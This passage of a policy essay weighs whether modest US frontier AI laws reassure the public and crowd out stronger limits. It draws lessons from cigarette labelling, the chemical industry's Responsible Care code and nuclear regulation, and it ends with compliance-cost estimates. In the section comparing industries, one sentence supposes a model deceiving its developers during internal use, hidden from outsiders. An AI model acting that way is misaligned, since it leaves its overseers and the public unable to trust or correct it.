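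Comparing countries does not show how a law affected opinion, because the countries differ in too many other ways. Germans, who live under the EU's AI Act, were somewhat less supportive of regulation than Americans or Britons, as P3 would predict. But support was among the highest in China, where the state controls AI closely, and was lower in Brazil than in Britain.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust in the government, AI companies and the technology predicts support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. But the survey took place before any frontier AI law existed, so it could not measure a law's effect on trust.

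A more direct experiment would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would read nothing about regulation, the second would read that the law makes AI companies publish safety plans, and the third would read this and also that companies choose their own limits. Researchers would then ask everyone whether the government should license frontier models. If support fell only in the second group, that would favour P3 and suggest that fuller information could prevent the harm.

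### From a survey answer to a law

The crowding-out experiments mostly tested voluntary programmes, personal habits or nudges, and a binding law could have a larger or smaller effect. A law might reassure people more because the government backs it. But unlike a voluntary programme, it also creates officials whose job is to look for problems, and legislators who pass it learn that they can regulate the industry.

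The experiments also measured opinions within minutes of people reading about a policy. Outside an experiment, someone who has never heard of SB 53 cannot feel reassured by it, and someone who has heard of it may forget it by the next election. But the employment cases suggest that a misplaced inference can become more common over decades as lawyers repeat it and judges get used to it, which a short survey would not detect.

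Even when a fall in support lasts, its size does not by itself determine *d*, the loss in the chance of real limits. A 15-point drop leaves a policy with a majority if it started at 70 percent, but not if it started at 55. Legislators also respond to donors, party leaders and events, so a policy can fail with majority support or pass without it.

Later state laws offer a rough check. While SB 53 was still a bill, it required audits starting in 2030, and one supporter of audits worried that this would discourage legislators from requiring them sooner. California dropped the audits, but Illinois required them less than a year after SB 53 became law, so the weaker law evidently did not persuade Illinois legislators that the problem was solved. Still, neither Illinois nor New York went on to limit training or releases. P3 predicts this, but it would also have happened if legislators had never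 had much interest in such limits.

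## Did regulation make the tobacco industry respectable?

The crowding-out experiments measured opinion within minutes, and the first American frontier AI law is about a year old. The United States has regulated cigarettes for six decades, long enough to see whether a weak law protected the industry. Congress required a mild warning label in 1965. In 2009 it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes, with the support of the largest manufacturer, Philip Morris.

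While California was considering SB 53, technology experts cited the delay in regulating tobacco as a reason to act quickly, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*. But the United States already had a modest cigarette law for most of that delay.

### The warning label of 1965

In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health doctor, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Within months the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, adopted a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to warn that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases, and the tobacco companies turned to Congress.

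The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 replaced the FTC's rule with one sentence on the pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." It required no warning in advertisements and barred the FTC from requiring one until July 1969. It also barred states from requiring any other health statement on packs. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report behind SB 53, that tobacco companies lobbied for the single line and resisted stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack.

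The act also had two features that worked against the industry. It required federal agencies to report regularly to Congress on cigarette advertising and the health effects of smoking, so officials had to keep publishing unfavorable findings. And because the limit on the FTC expired in 1969, Congress had to return to the subject. Congress then adopted a firmer warning, which cited the Surgeon General, and banned cigarette commercials on radio and television from January 1971. Carol and Jordan Steiker recommended both mandatory reporting and expiry dates to keep reforms from entrenching what they regulate.

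### The label as a defence in court

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Among other claims, her family's lawsuit accused three cigarette companies of failing to warn her properly. The companies answered that their packs carried the warning label Congress required, so no state court could demand more.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a divided Supreme Court accepted part of this argument. The 1965 law only stopped states from requiring a different statement, and it did not block lawsuits for damages. But in 1969 Congress barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" about smoking and health on cigarette advertising, and the Court decided that a jury's award of damages could amount to such a requirement. Smokers could therefore no longer win by arguing that advertisements after 1969 should have carried clearer warnings,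 though they could still sue over lies, broken promises and conspiracies to hide evidence.

This defence came from the clause that overrode state law and did not depend on anyone thinking well of the companies.

The companies also told juries that smokers knew the risk and had chosen it. The label helped this argument by making a manufacturer look as if it had done its duty, as critics of modest AI rules would expect. But the argument could succeed without the label. At the Cipollone trial in 1988, the jury assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to Rose Cipollone, who had smoked for more than twenty years before any pack carried a warning.

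### Why Philip Morris asked for a regulator

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, and Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that Congress had never given the agency this power. Shortly afterwards, Philip Morris began calling on Congress to grant the FDA some of that power.

Outsiders can study Philip Morris's reasons for seeking regulation in unusual detail because lawsuits forced the industry to publish its internal files, about 40 million pages according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, examined about 3,000 relevant documents, most from 2000 and 2001. They concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees'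 morale.

In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the Philip Morris board that regulation was part of a larger plan to make people see the company as normal and legitimate. The company's polling suggested that the plan could work, because the share of adults with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. In public, the company talked more about predictable rules, because its focus groups found business motives easier to believe than moral ones.

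The company also wanted to avoid harsher regulation. Landman, writing for the advocacy site PR Watch, describes a confidential 1998 paper in which a company lawyer, Mark Berlind, warned that the FDA has to ban drugs and medical devices that are not safe and effective. Applying that standard to cigarettes could lead to "a new Prohibition". Berlind recommended supporting a law that would let informed adults continue to accept the risks of smoking. The company thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one.

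McDaniel and Malone found that Philip Morris worked hard to make its proposal look like the middle ground. One poll asked voters to choose between no further regulation and regulating the industry almost out of existence, then offered a compromise close to the company's position, which 70 percent accepted. The company's public relations firm prepared materials for a congressman sponsoring a bill the company liked, although Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company did not back it. Philip Morris found it useful that other tobacco companies opposed the bill. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that their opposition would keep the effort "from being construed as 'pro-tobacco'".

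According to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), the company also planned to divide public health groups. In 2001 four of the largest groups attacked a bill it favoured because companies could have used a clause protecting the taste of cigarettes to resist changes to them. In 2004 the same four groups and Philip Morris supported a stronger bill. It failed, but a Philip Morris executive soon used the shared support to claim publicly that the company had "partnered" with leading health organizations. The organizations wrote to demand that the company stop saying so.

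The documents show what the company hoped for, and the people who wrote them had little reason to pretend. They don't show that the public responded as the company hoped, or that the company would have supported any law, however strict, for the sake of its image.

### What Congress enacted in 2009

Philip Morris supported the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which passed in June 2009, while rivals such as Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's main brand. The company sold about half of all U.S. cigarettes, and limits on marketing make it harder for smaller brands to win over the leader's customers. Philip Morris's files from 2001 show how far the final law departed from what the company had sought.

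| Issue | What Philip Morris sought around 2001 | What Congress enacted in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on cigarettes | Respect for adults' "right" to smoke | The FDA may not ban cigarettes as a class |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Taste | No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing | No such protection; most flavours banned, except menthol |
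| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Pictures and text on the top half of the front and back |
| The words "light" and "ultra light" | Keep them | Banned unless the FDA agrees |
| Products sold as less risky | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | The FDA must also consider the health of the whole population |
| State law | Keep the ban on different state warnings | Kept, but states may limit when, where and how companies advertise |

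In the 2009 Tobacco Control Act, Philip Morris kept the points that mattered most to its survival and lost several others. The act went much further than modest AI regulation, because it lets the FDA decide what goes into a cigarette and block new products from sale. The 1965 warning label requirement is a closer match for SB 53.

Opponents of smoking had warned for years that FDA authority over tobacco would become an endorsement. *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005), a post on a tobacco policy blog, predicted that an FDA "stamp of approval" would make cigarettes seem less harmful, that legislators would think the problem was solved, and that lawsuits against the companies would end.

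Congress tried to prevent the first of these. The 2009 act forbids companies to tell consumers, directly or by implication, that the FDA has approved or endorsed a tobacco product or considers it safe. They also may not suggest that a product is less harmful because the FDA regulates or inspects it, or because it meets the agency's requirements. This last rule covers more than lies, since a manufacturer could truthfully state that its cigarettes comply with federal rules and still mislead people about their safety. But the clause controls only what companies tell consumers, so smokers can still reach the same conclusion on their own.

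Philip Morris had reason to think that regulation might reassure people about smoking. In its 2001 poll, 63 percent of respondents agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents were predicting what other people would believe, and few of them may have expected to be fooled themselves.

### Did the companies become respectable?

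Regulation helped the industry less in court than critics feared. Philip Morris cited its support for FDA authority when the Justice Department sued the major companies for racketeering, but Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. Much as the blog had predicted, the companies asked her to lift her orders after the 2009 act passed, arguing that the FDA now supervised them. She refused, and an appeals court agreed with her in 2012. Congress also wrote the act so that it would not change companies' liability under state product liability law. These judges were less willing to accept FDA supervision as proof of good conduct than the judges in the employment cases were to accept a company's grievance office.

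The industry's reputation did not recover much either. In *The Big Why*, McDaniel and Malone (2012) describe Philip Morris's search for a socially valuable role as a failure. The journalist Gunther, in *Can Big Tobacco redeem itself?*, calls the companies' reputations "toxic". He thinks distrust of the companies now slows the switch from cigarettes to less dangerous products that they also sell.

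However, the settlement documents had shown the public that the companies knew about the dangers while denying them. A regulator's approval may do more for the reputation of an industry without that record.

### Did the laws prolong smoking?

Federal surveys found that about 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 21 percent in 2009. Gunther puts the current figure below 10 percent. Smoking therefore fell by half in the 44 years after the first label law, and by more than half again in under 22 years after the second. Landman had predicted that smoking would keep falling very slowly if the FDA bill preserved the status quo. It fell faster, but the act alone does not account for the decline. The federal tax on cigarettes rose from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack two months before the act passed, many states raised their own taxes and banned smoking indoors, and many smokers switched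 to e-cigarettes.

The falling smoking rate doesn't settle the question, because smoking might have fallen even faster without the laws. The 1965 act prolonged smoking only if it displaced a stronger measure that would have reduced smoking more. It plausibly did displace a stronger measure, since the FTC had already adopted a stricter rule before Congress replaced it. But it's doubtful that the FTC's rule would have reduced smoking more, because it was also only a warning. In terms of the earlier comparison, *d* was large, but *L*, the value of the lost measure, may have been small.

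The industry may have gained more by delaying lawsuits. If smokers could have won cases over inadequate warnings in the 1970s and 1980s, the industry's internal documents might have come out years earlier. But smokers also lost many cases for other reasons, including jurors' belief that people chose to smoke.

The ban on broadcast cigarette commercials is the clearest sign that a cigarette rule could increase smoking. From 1967, federal regulators made stations that ran cigarette commercials also carry anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption per adult fell. When the ban ended the commercials in 1971, most of the free anti-smoking messages, the industry's most visible opposition, disappeared too, and consumption rose for the next few years.

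Bommasani and colleagues write that the weak 1965 label "inhibited" larger changes in smoking behaviour, but they give no figure. McDaniel and Malone ended their 2005 study by asking whether a law that Philip Morris supported would reduce deaths, but did not answer the question. Estimating the label's effect would require a believable account of what Congress, the FTC and the states would have done otherwise, which smoking figures alone can't provide.

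The 2009 act might still produce its largest benefit. In January 2025 the FDA proposed capping nicotine at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, a level at which it expects cigarettes to be barely addictive, if at all. It estimated that the cap would prevent 4.3 million deaths by 2100. But the proposal came more than fifteen years after Congress gave the agency the power to make it. Manufacturers would have two years to comply after a final rule, so no cigarette on sale in 2026 has to meet the limit. Lawsuits also kept the picture warnings off packs for more than fifteen years. In September 2026 the FDA said it would consider changing how it reviews new tobacco products, citing recent court decisions and a lawsuit in Texas (FDA 2026).

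### What California took from tobacco

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco to argue for disclosure. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that emphasized doubt, and the public learned this mainly through litigation. Frontier AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers publish information about risks and safety practices before victims have to sue for it.

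The report calls for independent verification as well as disclosure, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. SB 53 adopted the disclosure requirement but left out independent audits. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that developers whose safety information is public and independently verified would be better protected from lawsuits. Cigarette warning labels show the risk of protecting companies from lawsuits without that verification.

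They say they do not assume AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, and they note that many AI companies have acknowledged the need for transparency. But Philip Morris was also publicly asking for regulation by 2000, so this acknowledgment distinguishes the two industries less than it seems to.

Their other distinctions are stronger. Smokers can greatly reduce their own risk by quitting, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society. A country can also regulate cigarettes within its borders despite some smuggling, whereas computing technology crosses borders easily.

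Because independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s without the companies' help, the public learned little from the 1965 cigarette label that scientists had not already published. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased AI model in the same way, so they could learn more from a disclosure law than the public learned from the label.

Reassurance would also influence the AI race through different people. Cigarette companies needed millions of customers to keep smoking, and a smoker who felt reassured could put off quitting. A frontier developer can keep training larger models without persuading the public of anything, as long as investors pay for the computers and governments permit it.

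## Did regulation protect the chemical and nuclear industries?

Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies, like frontier AI developers, depend more on governments and investors than on individual customers. A single accident in either industry can kill many people, which is the danger the American frontier AI laws address. In the United States, chemical companies could for decades sell most of their products without showing that they were safe, while nobody could build or run a nuclear plant without a federal licence.

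### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful manufacturers suffered for the mistakes of careless ones.

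In October 1989 the chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code of conduct, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, writes that trade associations have adopted them in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. It required companies to have programmes and specialist staff, but each company set its own targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but the code did not say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Frontier developers have similar freedom under their safety frameworks.

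Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". American antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a shared agreement.

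King and Lenox thought the code might have two effects. Meetings between executives could embarrass the worst polluters and spread good methods. But membership could also act as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look careful. After an accident, a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. This second effect is an example of P2, the claim that people mistake compliance for responsibility, applied to a voluntary code.

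### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested the code with the federal register of factories' toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996. Their sample included 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, calculated the emissions expected from a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and gave poor scores to factories that emitted more.

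Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their branch. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period.

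The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1989, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' emissions fell only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest the code may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

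Comparing members with non-members has another weakness, because companies chose whether to join. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to reduce, they would have improved slowly with or without the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this effect by using influences on membership that should not directly affect a particular plant's pollution. For example, a company might join because officials in New Jersey are pressing it to clean up a plant there. Its plant in Louisiana then enters the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so any later change in that plant's pollution is more likely to result from membership.

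Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. The size of the effect depends on the method. In an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they measured pollution per employee and found no reduction on average, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some calculations. Their approach also assumes that a cleaner method developed at one plant does not spread to the company's others.

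Neither study found that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent. When they instead paired members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved about $180 million a year.

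The difference may exist because neighbours, newspapers and insurers notice an explosion, while gradual emissions appear only in statistics that few people read. A company that wants to protect its reputation therefore has more reason to prevent the explosion. The studies did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the smoke screen, which works only while outsiders cannot see how a company behaves.

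The association later tightened the programme. In a 2002 article on King and Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*), the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. They could do this research because the law made factories report comparable numbers, whether or not the companies had joined the code.

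It is less clear whether Responsible Care delayed regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it had limited success, because in 1990, a year after the association adopted the code, Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act and required plants to match the best pollution controls in their industry for nearly 190 hazardous chemicals. The bill was already under discussion when the code appeared, so its passage is only weak evidence against P3, the claim that reassurance reduces pressure for real limits.

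### Sixty-two thousand untested chemicals

The industry also operated under a law that was weak in practice. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to restrict or ban dangerous industrial chemicals, which on paper went well beyond modest regulation. But about 62,000 chemicals were already on sale when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them unless the agency showed that they posed an unreasonable risk.

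The agency usually lacked the evidence to show this. Stephenson (2009) explained the problem to Congress in *Chemical Regulation*, on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. It also had to write a separate rule, which could take two to ten years. In more than three decades, the EPA required tests on only about 200 chemicals.

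Companies had little reason to run such tests voluntarily, because a test could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and reveal a danger that the company would then have to report. About 85 percent of the notices for new chemicals contained no health or safety data. Companies claimed some information was confidential in about 95 percent of the notices, and the EPA lacked the staff to challenge most of these claims. In 1994 the GAO reported that the EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2 percent of the 62,000 older chemicals.

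The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which causes lung cancer. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban because it found the agency's evidence insufficient. Over the next 18 years, the EPA did not complete another ban or limit under that part of the law. It restricted five existing chemicals between 1976 and 2009.

The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) clearly protected the chemical industry's products by making the government prove they were dangerous. There is less evidence that it made people trust the companies, whose public standing collapsed in the 1980s. In 2011 Cal Dooley, president of the American Chemistry Council, told the Senate that the public fundamentally lacked confidence in the federal system for managing chemicals. In *It's Time to Modernize TSCA*, he complained that retailers were dropping products, people were suing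 companies, and states were passing their own bans.

Dooley wanted a stronger federal law to restore that confidence. His association proposed letting the EPA demand data without first proving risk and impose measures ranging from warning labels to bans. The industry also wanted federal law to override state law. According to K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016), companies were increasingly worried about the cost of complying with different state rules, and disagreements over the override had defeated earlier attempts at reform.

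Congress amended the law in June 2016. The EPA must now review chemicals already on the market, generally within three years of starting each review, and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk. People can sue if it misses its deadlines. In exchange, the industry got a partial override of state law. That January, The Intercept had warned in *Toxic "Reform" Law Will Gut State Rules on Dangerous Chemicals* (2016) that the bills might nullify the work of states such as Maine and California. But the final act kept state restrictions in place before 22 April 2016, as a California senator explained in the Congressional Record (2016), and let states apply for waivers. Toxic-Free Future, which campaigns against toxic chemicals, says in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* that the law weakened the states too much but left them able to act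 on many chemicals, if not most.

The trade association now tells the public that the act "subjects all chemicals to an EPA review for the first time". A reader could easily take this to mean that the EPA has reviewed all chemicals, but the agency has struggled to meet its deadlines, a problem the GAO attributed partly to poor workforce planning. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The agency had found in 2020 that 47 of 53 uses of the solvent posed an unreasonable risk, and the rule would have ended all but 13 uses. According to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026), the judges said that the EPA should have assessed each use separately instead of judging the chemical as a whole. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* called it the most influential ruling on the act since the asbestos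 case.

The 40 years between the two laws seem to support critics who say that a weak law delays a strong one. But Karakitsos (2026) told Congress that the failure of the 1976 act had led states to write their own rules, and that those rules helped persuade the industry to accept a stronger federal law. A weak law can therefore increase pressure for a better one if its failure is obvious and states remain free to act. This history can't show whether Congress would have passed a stronger law sooner if it had passed nothing in 1976.

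### A regulator that promoted what it regulated

Nuclear power began with much stronger official approval. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It also gave the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear programme, two conflicting tasks. The commission had to encourage the new industry while also licensing its plants and protecting the public from them.

Companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because an accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited compensation for any one accident to $560 million, with private insurers paying the first $60 million and the government the rest. The companies could then build plants without risking bankruptcy,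 while the public carried most of the risk of a very large disaster.

Illinois's SB 3444 would also have shielded companies from liability, but it would have taken away victims' negligence claims without giving them a fund in return. Price-Anderson, by contrast, guaranteed victims some money, and from 1966 companies had to give up certain legal defences after a serious accident so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 Congress began shifting the government's share of the cost to reactor owners, each of which would have to contribute after an accident at any plant.

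The commission's approval lost value as people noticed its conflict of interest. In 1971 a federal court ruled that it had failed to take environmental law seriously when licensing plants. At public hearings the following year, some of the government's own experts doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the promotion of nuclear power to a different agency.

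### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

The separation did not restore public confidence for long. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, about three months after entering commercial service under an NRC licence. Little radiation escaped, but tens of thousands of people left the area. Support for new plants fell in national polls, and by the early 1980s more Americans opposed building them than favoured it.

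The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. It reports the ratings to the company's executives but does not publish them. In 2000 King and Lenox contrasted it with Responsible Care. They cited the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and they attributed its success partly to a government regulator that could punish companies. The institute had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. There were also few nuclear companies, and regulation limited competition between them.

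An AI inspection body would lack both advantages. Frontier developers compete directly, and no U.S. regulator could shut down a model based on the body's report.

A safety regulator's approval did not guarantee that a community would accept a plant. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor, but local and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan because they did not believe it could work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted a full licence in April 1989, but the utility had already agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the state could close it.

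### Why did construction stop?

American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, and they cancelled every one they had ordered from 1975 onwards. The industry's supporters mostly blame regulation. Safety rules multiplied through the 1970s, including after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The Three Mile Island accident led to many more, covering control rooms, operator training and emergency planning. Builders often had to change half-finished plants, and the delays added interest to their debt. Plants completed in the 1980s commonly took more than ten years to build and cost several times as much, after inflation, as those completed around 1970.

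Others reply that utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand grew about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterward, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind and cancelled many coal plants too. Interest rates rose sharply, which hurt projects that had to borrow for years before earning anything. Many utilities also managed construction badly and built each reactor to a different design, so they lost the savings that come from repeating a design.

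The timing suggests that the second view better explains why new orders ended. Regulation better explains why plants already under construction became so expensive, though poor management and high interest rates made each delay worse. Supporters of regulation add that some of the cost went towards making plants safer, since Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island had shown that earlier plants were less safe than their owners and regulators had claimed.

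On either view, decades of official approval did not protect the industry from losing public support or from rising costs. This counts against P2 only for rules that let a regulator demand changes before granting approval. The NRC could do so before it let a plant open, so every new rule affected construction. A disclosure law gives its regulator no such power.

### Which industry do the AI rules resemble?

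| Question | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certified safety? | Companies themselves; under Responsible Care, outside certifiers from 2005 | A government commission, with industry inspectors after 1979 | Companies themselves; in Illinois, a hired auditor will check compliance from 2028 |
| Who bore liability? | Companies, under ordinary law | Plant owners and, at first, the government, up to a fixed limit | Companies, under ordinary law |
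| Could outsiders see accidents? | Explosions and major leaks, but rarely slow poisoning | Usually, though industry inspections were confidential | Sometimes; incident reports go to the state in confidence |
| Could regulators refuse a licence? | They could block a new chemical, but older ones needed no approval | Yes, before construction and before operation | No in the United States; the EU can withdraw a model after release |

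The AI rules handle certification much as Responsible Care did. California and New York rely on the company's own account of its safety work, as the chemical association did in 1989. Illinois has moved towards Responsible Care's later version, which used outside certifiers. No government office has certified a frontier model the way the NRC certified Shoreham, so AI companies have a weaker endorsement to show the public. That endorsement may also hold up better after an accident, because the accident would not discredit any official judgement that the model was safe.

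AI companies also remain liable in much the same way as chemical companies, and they can cite their frameworks in court, as King and Lenox expected a manufacturer to cite its membership. The federal government has not capped their liability as it did for nuclear operators in Price-Anderson.

AI accidents, like chemical ones, vary widely in how visible they are to the public. People will notice a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, as they would notice an explosion. A model that deceives its developers during internal use is more like a slow leak, because outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them. If frontier developers behave as the members of Responsible Care did, they will work harder to prevent visible accidents than hidden ones.

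American AI laws give the government less power to block a product than the laws governing either the chemical or the nuclear industry. A chemical company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical, and the agency could block it. Companies may offer frontier models in the United States without anyone's approval, much as they could keep selling the 62,000 chemicals already on the market in 1979. If Congress later creates a licensing system, it will have to decide what to do about the models already in use. In 1976 it let existing chemicals stay on the market until the government could prove them dangerous, and most stayed there for decades without a review.

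## Do modest rules cost enough to slow anyone down?

No American official can delay a frontier model the way nuclear regulators delayed reactors. Defenders of modest AI rules reply that compliance still takes staff, money and time, which should slow developers at least a little. If so, P1, the claim that modest rules do not affect the pace of development, is false. Published cost estimates and the companies' finances allow a rough check.

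### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). In December 2023, as negotiators were settling the EU's AI Act, the think tank estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version then under discussion. That version required developers to evaluate their models with independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the think tank assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend more than five months on testing, and added about €410,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was roughly €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of the €2 billion it thought a developer would have to invest in such a model. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing, the share rose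 to 1.34 percent.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used these figures to argue for them. Some of its assumptions raised the estimates, such as that a model would fail its first outside evaluation and need another. But it had few data, called its estimates back-of-the-envelope calculations, and based them on a text that differs from the final act.

An opponent of regulation also arrived at a small number. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) had several AI models read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. This is a weak method, and Rinehart himself took the wide range as a sign that nobody could predict the cost. Still, even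 the highest estimate amounts to less than a year and a half of one person's work, and the bill the models read was more demanding than the law New York adopted, since it included outside audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

*SB 53 FAQs*, written by a supporter of California's SB 53 about an earlier draft, argued that the bill would add minimal cost for a company already complying with similar laws in New York and Michigan. That argument is partly circular, because some law has to come first and California's did. For the Illinois audits, the nearest guide is The Future Society's figure of €410,000 for an outside evaluation, though checking a company's compliance is different work from testing a model.

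Official figures are no more reliable. The US Commerce Department once proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three business groups said this was far too low, and that federal agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgement for such numbers. GAO auditors found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

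Much larger percentages have circulated in Europe, but they concern different companies. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, complained that critics of the AI Act were misusing a 17 percent cost figure from its study. The figure applied only to high-risk AI systems at companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's finances became public in 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, or about $7.6 million an hour. The table shows how long the company took to earn each amount at that rate, with Rinehart's hours priced at $395, the highest market rate he quotes for any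 kind of compliance work.

| Cost or penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act compliance, first year, highest estimate | $1.1 million | 9 minutes |
| SB 53, maximum fine per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, maximum fine for a repeat violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| RAISE Act as drafted in June 2025, 5% to 15% of computing cost, on a $100 million training run | $5 million to $15 million | 40 minutes to 2 hours |
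| SB 1047, 10% to 30% of computing cost, on a $100 million training run | $10 million to $30 million | 1 to 4 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover, counting only January to September 2026 | $1 billion | 5 days |

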